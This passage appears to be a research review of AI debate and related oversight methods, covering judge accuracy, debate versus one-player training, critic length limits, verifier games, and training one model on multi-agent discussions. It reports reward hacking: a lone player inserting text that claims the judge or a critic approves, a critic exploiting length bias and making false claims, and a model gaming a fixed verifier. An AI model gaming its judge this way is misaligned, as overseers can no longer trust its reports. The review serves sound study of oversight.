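| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |

Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which asked the models to answer from the false point of view but to change their minds if given good enough reasons. A model could fail to change its answer because it was following the first instruction, which people who hold a false belief have not been given.

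How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A developer who only wants correct verdicts can use a judge that thinks nothing like a person, as long as it is accurate on the relevant questions and debaters can't learn to exploit it. But Kosoy's AI and the predictor in Hubinger's market making both have to predict what a particular person would conclude. For that purpose, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than people do is a bad model of them. Suppose a person judges 58% of debates correctly, a model judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on only 56% of debates, so the model predicts the person's verdict hardly better than a coin toss.

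Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were supposed to imitate people with particular beliefs, yet they scored 8 points higher than the people did. Lang and Forré foresaw this difficulty with prompting a model to think like a human evaluator. If designers used such judges to set Q's prior about people, the prior would overestimate how well people judge debates.

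## Training experiments with one player and with two

Several groups have used a judge to train or score models, with and without an opponent, to test whether the opponent limits reward hacking and improves answers.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early experiment in which a model practised debating against itself about short stories. The judge could see the stories only through the debaters' quotations. Training the model this way made the judge more accurate in debates but not in consultancies. However, the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the study couldn't test whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. In later studies, the first player chooses an answer and the researchers measure how often it is right.

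### Adding a critic to training

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge had to mark work by a better mathematician. The researchers knew the right answers but used them as rewards in only one of three kinds of training:

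| Training | What decides Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | The judge's votes after reading her solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge's votes after reading her solution and Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | Whether her final answer is right | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on true answers gives a rough ceiling. Debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between one-player training and that ceiling.

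Comparing only peak accuracy understates the benefit of debate. The lone player's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, but accuracy under debate stayed close to its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so they would value accuracy that stays near its peak more than an extra 2 points at the peak.

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

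MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.58. If the player then learns to get almost anything accepted, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. It would still be right 75% of the time, but its MCC would be only 0.08. The judge's MCC fell steadily in one-player training but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

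In one of the test problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The lone player reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, so the correct total is 704. The player said it was confident, and the judge repeated its reasoning and accepted 128, though a critic could have exposed the error just by asking about letter 9.

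By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the lone player's solutions contained text that presented the judge or the missing critic as approving the answer. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Such habits carry over easily from one problem to another because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same while the mathematics changes. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems and concluded that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them.

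### Other differences between the two kinds of training

Besides competition, debate gave the judge up to 150 more words to read, written by a model that soon knew more than the judge did. Elasky and colleagues tested a similar addition without training, by giving the judge arguments from two independent consultants instead of one. On programming problems this didn't close the gap with debate, so more text on the same side doesn't seem to be enough.

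Slower learning is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, because training two players is less stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. A model that learns more slowly should also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so debate may have looked more stable partly because of this delay. The delay doesn't easily explain debate's higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too. One-player runs at the lower rate would help to test how much the learning rate matters.

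There were also few runs. The four debate runs differed in their word limits or instructions, and the three one-player runs differed only in their random seeds. Kenton and colleagues pooled the runs in each group and put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Finally, the judge was a model closely related to the one it judged. People may respond differently to the same critiques, as they did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

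### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

An opponent can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues then limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding the limit. All three limits worked about equally well. The researchers think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default teach a player to exploit the judge. The drawback of a limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

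Even with the limits, Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. He also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, which occasionally won him a few votes but seldom a majority. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher when the judge ruled against Alice.

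Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its answer under fifty words. The lone player began exploiting this judge sooner. A critique slowed the exploitation, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, the weak judge trained Alice to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critique. In early tests, adding a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge.

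The players' conduct was less encouraging. Under the weak judge, Bob often made false claims about Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but her replies also relied heavily on persuasion. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the result only tentative support for longer debates.

They contrast their findings with those of a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026. In that experiment, debate training also raised the accuracy of solutions, but the critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

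Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which solutions get more reward than others. A judge that accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones still gives correct solutions four times as much reward on average. The training signal disappears only when the critic can get the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of problems. Wells and others used easier problems that their model could already mostly solve and mark, then handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words). Harder problems gave both players something to learn, which may have made finding real errors a better strategy for Bob. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different models and rules. The limit on Bob's length may matter at least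 as much, since he took over Kenton and colleagues' own debates when there was no limit.

Another way to restrain a critic is to check its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic identifies one requirement that it predicts an answer fails to meet, and an outside validator decides whether the answer meets it. The critic and the model that wrote the answer are both trained on the result. If the validator is reliable, the critic can't win by persuasion alone, but the method works only when the validator can check the disputed requirement.

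### Whether the critic has to learn as well

If a fixed critic did as well as one that trains alongside Alice, only one model would need training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that Bob, the critic, has to learn with Alice.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, points the other way. Instead of training models, the group generated many answers and selected the ones that did best with a judge, which is a cheap imitation of what training does. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. To imitate training the proposer, the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the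 one with the highest score. The solution ranked r-th from the bottom then has probability

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

of being the one they keep. For n = 10, the top solution's chance is 18%, compared with 2% if they picked one solution at random. They could imitate training the critic in the same way, by favouring the critiques that lowered the score most.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, but selection raised accuracy when the judge first read an ordinary critique. Favouring the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. On programming and puzzles, adding a rebuttal helped, and debate worked better than giving the proposer an equal amount of extra thinking. On proofs, the rebuttal did harm, and extra thinking worked better than debate.

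The experiment had only 28 questions, and its margins of error are wide enough to allow a small benefit from a better critic. Because it selected among ready-made answers, it also couldn't reveal a trick that a model would discover during long training and then use on every problem. A fixed critic is most likely to fail against such tricks. Kenton and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to real training, although their runs with fixed critics were preliminary.

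In a follow-up, one of the researchers averaged the judge's scores over ten ordinary critiques of each solution instead of using the harshest of the ten. Averaging brought a large gain, while looking for the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of a critic's value may therefore come from giving the judge several independent looks at an answer, which doesn't require an opponent trying to win.

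One example suggests that the judge didn't always check the critiques carefully. A program had to calculate how long a random walker takes, on average, to visit every point of a certain kind of tree. The most successful critique correctly said that the program's formula fails on a simple tree with a centre and two ends, where the formula gives 6. But the critique said the answer should be 4. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The judge agreed with the critique completely, so it reached the right verdict but accepted a false calculation.

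Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a critique helps. They measured how well a weaker model could mark a stronger model's answers, without training any models. In their debates, the critic may agree with the proposer. Their score for judges gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for two others. With simpler instructions for the judge, one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.

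Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because a model that earns rewards for bad work will produce more of it. In one case, a program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

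Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to summarise objections instead of testing them. For one pair, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts in consultancy, but in 31% in debate. These experiments don't test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

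### Training a verifier to question one prover or two

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments was not trained. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares games in which the verifier is trained along with the provers, using examples with known answers. In one game, a single prover always tries to get its claim accepted, whether or not it is true, and the verifier questions it over several rounds. Another game is a debate between opposing provers. In a third, two provers have the same goal but can't communicate with each other, so the verifier can cross-examine them and look for contradictions.

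In the main test, GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, had to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, accuracy was around 11% higher than for a verifier trained alone, whether the verifier questioned one prover or cross-examined two. Debate raised accuracy by less. The number of programs that the verifier misjudged on all ten attempts was lowest with cross-examination.

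Some of debate's disadvantage came from the training method. The verifier began by rejecting too many programs, and training strengthened this tendency because the verifier learned only from the cases it got right. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true ones during training, the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged fell in all the games, and debate did particularly well by this measure.

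In a smaller test, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same structure. With one prover, it learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly, but neither game with two provers helped. One simple check that works is to pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day think a second prover makes this check harder to learn.

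Two provers aren't always better than one, and two that cooperate can do better than two that compete. But the verifier could learn to ask good questions only because the researchers had the right answers, which would be much harder to get for the tasks that debate is meant for.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for debate apply to players at or near equilibrium, so the UK AISI safety case needs evidence that training brings players to that point. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether it does in prover-estimator debate, using language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. The estimator gave probabilities for the prover's subclaims, and larger models judged the final subclaims.

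Neither player improved much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate between larger models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept answering close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty at equilibrium don't ensure that ordinary training will find that equilibrium. They regard this problem as structural, not merely a matter of scale, but their results support that second claim less well than the first. The smallest prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the experiment couldn't show where its incentives would have led. They also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and the largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds. They describe a one-model baseline but report no result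 for it, so the study doesn't show whether one player would have learned more.

Kenton and colleagues found better signs that training was settling. They matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies.

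Training may have settled down without both players becoming honest, or as good as they could be. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for marking solutions correctly, as checked against the true answers, and he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

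### How close these experiments come to a single-AI replacement

None of these experiments trained the kind of single AI that Kosoy proposed. The lone player in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had no prior about debates, so its decline shows only that removing the critic is harmful when rewards come from verdicts reached after hearing only one side.

Telling a model about an opponent doesn't give it that prior. The lone player's instructions warned that Bob would search its solution for any error, and the judge's instructions said that Bob was absent but would win if the answer was wrong. Since no critique affected the reward, the player learned to supply Bob's approval itself. Rewards also overrode instructions elsewhere in the experiment, where Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers but training brought her back to about the usual peak accuracy. If designers wrote an assumption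 about debates into a prompt and then trained the model on one-sided verdicts, the assumption would probably have little effect by the end of training.

*RLHS* (2025) keeps one player but changes the reward. Suppose someone buys a product on an AI's recommendation. The buyer, or a language model in the buyer's place, rates the advice only after another model has simulated whether the product meets the buyer's needs. The AI therefore has less to gain from making a bad product sound good. The rating is better informed, but by a simulated outcome instead of an opposing argument. The method wouldn't help with a flawed proof, for example, unless the simulation showed what went wrong when someone relied on the proof.

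Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic comes closest to Kosoy's single AI. Only the proposer's answers are selected for a high score, and that score is the judge's verdict after criticism. Averaging over several ordinary critiques makes the score an estimate of how the judge would typically rule after hearing objections, which is close to what Kosoy's AI would have to work out. However, the method still has to generate every critique, and it selects answers without training a model to produce better ones.

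A further experiment could train a network to predict the judge's verdict after criticism, then use that prediction to reward a single model. Hubinger's market making uses a similar predictor, but Gho and colleagues tested it without any training. With this reward, the single model might learn to exploit the predictor instead of the judge.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on an arithmetic puzzle against a fixed network that estimated its chance of success. The network's score for the model's attempts rose from about 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance, to over 80, while the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 78% to zero. Preparing the network better beforehand didn't prevent this, and the model kept exploiting the network unless the network kept learning from the model's latest attempts.

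The model in that experiment could follow the network's gradient directly, which probably made the weaknesses easier to find than in ordinary reinforcement learning. But a predictor of verdicts would probably need the same kind of updating. The developers would have to keep collecting critiques of the model's newest answers, and verdicts on those critiques, so they would still need a critic during training even if only one model received rewards.

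## Training one model on the debates of several

The most literal way to replace a debate with one AI is to train a single model to give the answers that several models would have reached through discussion. Researchers have tried this with discussions without a judge, in which models revise their answers after reading one another's. This work tests one premise of Kosoy's replacement argument, that a single AI can do the work of all the AIs in the original protocol.

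### Moving the discussion inside the model

In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) train the model in two stages. They first fine-tune it on the structure of debates, then use length limits and rewards that change on a schedule to move the discussion out of the text and into the model's internal activations. Across several models and benchmarks, the trained models did as well as an explicit debate or better, using up to 93% fewer tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write).

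To find out what had happened to the participants, Yi and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations or subtracting it to see how the output changes. They found separate directions that corresponded to different participants' perspectives. They also trained models on debates with malicious participants, then suppressed those participants by steering against them. This harmed the models' general performance less than steering ordinary models did. Because the researchers had planted the malicious participants themselves, it's unclear whether steering would work as well on a harmful tendency that nobody had planted.

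There is a theoretical reason to expect one model to be enough. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a model that can read everything relevant, C, with a group that must decide from messages, M, that its members wrote after reading C. The lowest error rate achievable from C can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M, because the single model could write the messages itself and then decide as the group would. Kosoy's argument uses the same reasoning when Q falls back on simulating a debate.

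The result assumes that the model uses what it reads perfectly. Real models can lose track of long or noisy text, and dividing the work may then help. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, and allowed every system the same number of reasoning tokens. The single model scored best, or statistically tied for best, at every token limit except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39% accuracy and a two-model debate averaged 38%.

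A model may even develop a kind of inner discussion without being shown one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. In smaller training experiments, these habits became more common when models were rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting. But the voices in such a model share one reward, so none gains by proving another wrong.

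### How much a discussion adds to a vote

A group might beat a single model only because it produces more answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by comparing discussions among five copies of a model with a simple vote on five separate answers. On seven benchmarks, one Qwen model averaged 72% alone, 74% with the best form of discussion and 77% with a vote. A Llama model averaged 62%, 70% and 72%.

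Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, discussion leaves a model's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Suppose a model puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is 60% confident in the right answer. It reads answers from five similar models and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. On average, three of the five are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, which is still 60%, though any one discussion may raise or lower the model's confidence. A majority vote among the five would be right 68% of the time if their answers were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right.

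In the proof, the models count one another's answers without checking the reasoning. Real models sometimes find mistakes, but this may not justify the extra computation. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 fairly small models on four kinds of question. Average accuracy was 80.4% for one answer, 84.4% for three copies of a model discussing over three rounds, and 84.8% for a vote among nine separate answers. The discussion and the vote generated about the same amount of text, but the discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models had to reread one another's answers.

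A model trained on discussions might therefore be learning mainly to give the answer that would have won a vote. To find out whether it learns anything more from the discussions, researchers would need to compare it with a model trained on votes alone.

### Rewarding agreement with the group

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, present a method that they say needs no known answers. Several models answer a question. If they disagree, each has to look for errors in its own answer, criticise two of the others, and add a new step of reasoning if it changes its mind. After at most five rounds, the group's answer is whatever they all agree on or, failing that, the majority's answer. A single model then trains on the reward

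2 × (1 if it gives the group's answer) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120).

A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens gets a reward of 2.68 if it matches the group's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't, whether or not the group was right. The appendix also lists an "answer correctness reward" without defining correctness, so training may have made some use of known answers.

On GSM-Plus, a set of difficult school mathematics problems, six models scored an average of 8.92 percentage points higher than their original versions and 2.38 points higher than a discussion among three models. Results elsewhere were less consistent, and one model lost 2.35 points on the easier GSM8K problems. A second round of training added little and sometimes undid part of the gain. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on simple votes, or a single model allowed as much computation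 as the group.

One test suggests that criticism wasn't the only source of improvement. Three of the models did 4.4 points worse on average when they trained only on problems that had caused a disagreement than when they trained on all the problems. Adding problems on which the group had agreed at once, without any criticism, evidently helped, perhaps only because it provided more examples.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) compares training on debates with training on votes. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Training then makes the majority's reasoning more likely and the minority's less likely. Across four small models and two mathematics benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of single answers by an average of 13 points. Similar training on a vote taken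 before the discussion raised it by 6. Discussion seems to provide a better training signal than a vote, although it requires an extra round of answers.

This training can penalize correct answers. In the problem about the secretary's letters, a confident model answered 128, but the correct answer was 704. If two copies settled on 128 and the third held out for 704, training would steer the model away from the third copy's correct reasoning. In a judged debate, the third copy could win by pointing out the others' mistake. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify a model's existing biases.

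### When the group shares a mistake

In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed what happens when the models in a discussion think alike. They suppose that a model reads a question x and the group's responses z₁ to zₙ, then infers the idea θ behind them. The probability it gives to each idea is proportional to

P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

Suppose a model reads a question and gives a wrong idea a probability of 60% and the right idea 40%. It then reads five responses, four supporting the wrong idea and one supporting the right one. If each response is twice as likely under the idea it supports, and the model treats the responses as independent, the odds in favour of the wrong idea rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2⁴ / 2 = 12, a probability of 92%. But if the four responses came from copies of one model that had learned the same mistake, they might be worth little more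 than one response as evidence. Counting them as one would have left the probability at 60%.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round will change the leading idea falls towards zero. They also prove that the group's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. Using different models may not help much, since developers train many of them on similar data.

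Small groups change their answers more readily than this limit suggests. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, when most copies of a model began with a wrong answer, discussion corrected the majority 42.9% of the time. In groups of different models, it did so 63.7% of the time. Even so, the mixed groups of three models scored about 1 point lower than a vote among answers from those models.

Estornell and Liu suggest keeping the most varied responses in each round and prompting models to refute misconceptions. These measures would matter even more when a model trains on the group's conclusions, because it also learns the group's mistakes. The trained model may then give the wrong answer without any record of a dissenting member's objections.

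### Rewarding correct answers

Known answers avoid this problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, use them in Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which trains one model both to solve problems and to weigh rival solutions:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. Each earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.
2. The researchers choose two of the solutions, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
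3. The model reads one as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. It has to identify where they conflict, criticise the mistakes, and then defend its answer or change it.
4. The new answers earn +1 or −1 in the same way, and the model trains on both sets of answers.

Their comparison model had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without the rival solutions. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new method raised the average accuracy of single answers from 52.7% to 56.3%. Because the method needs extra computation, Liu and colleagues also shortened it for a 4-billion-parameter model so that it used less than ordinary training did:

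| Training | Vote among five separate answers | Five copies after one round of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 200 steps | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Self-debate, 125 steps | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Self-debate, 200 steps | 54.2% | 57.7% |

The shorter training made the model better at discussion, but a vote among its separate answers gave slightly worse results. So the model learned to use reasoning from other people or models, and the improvement in its unaided answers may be partly due to the extra computation. The unaided answers are the relevant measure for anyone hoping to replace the group with a single model.

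*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses known answers. It has five copies of a large model discuss a problem and keeps the reasoning that reaches the correct answer, preferably where a copy made a mistake and corrected it after criticism. Smaller models then learn from this reasoning. The most reliable version uses another network to score each step. On average, the versions improved a single model's performance by 4.8%, leaving it only slightly behind the full group.

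### What a supervised debate would have to keep

These experiments support Kosoy's premise that one AI can do the work of several, at least on questions where researchers can score the answers. They provide much less evidence about oversight, because no model in a discussion earns a reward for exposing another's deception.

A single model trained on debates would have to keep several of their properties, including the ability to find mistakes, which researchers have begun to measure. Luo and colleagues had another model score their model's reasoning before and after their step-by-step training. The average score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07, and the score for locating errors rose from 1.97 to 2.78. Liu and colleagues scored their model's criticisms of rival solutions out of 9, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.7. The criticisms were still poor, scoring only 0.9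 out of 3 for mathematical and logical correctness. On one fairly easy benchmark, wrong solutions tended to be longer than right ones, and in one example repeated discussion moved more copies of the model towards a long wrong solution.

A model that can find a mistake also needs an incentive to reveal it. When one model with one reward argues both sides, it may lose the judge's approval by exposing an error. The single model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had no incentive to reveal mistakes, and it argued that its own answers were correct instead.

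The judge in a supervised debate also needs the discussion as evidence, which makes up much of the text that Yi and colleagues' method avoids generating. A model that holds the discussion internally could still write out objections on request, but the judge would need some assurance that it hadn't left out the most damaging one. The directions that Yi and colleagues found might eventually help an overseer look for a suppressed objection, though finding a participant's perspective is much easier than showing that the participant has no further objections.

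Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of compression preserves the incentive to reveal mistakes or the benefit to a weaker judge. Researchers could plant known flaws in a set of solutions and count how many a compressed model reveals, first when it earns rewards for finding them and then for getting the solutions accepted. If it revealed 80 out of 100 under the first reward and 20 under the second, it would have kept the critic's ability to find flaws but not the incentive to reveal them. Repeating the test with two opposed debaters, and recording the judge's verdicts in both versions, would show how much protection the second debater had provided.
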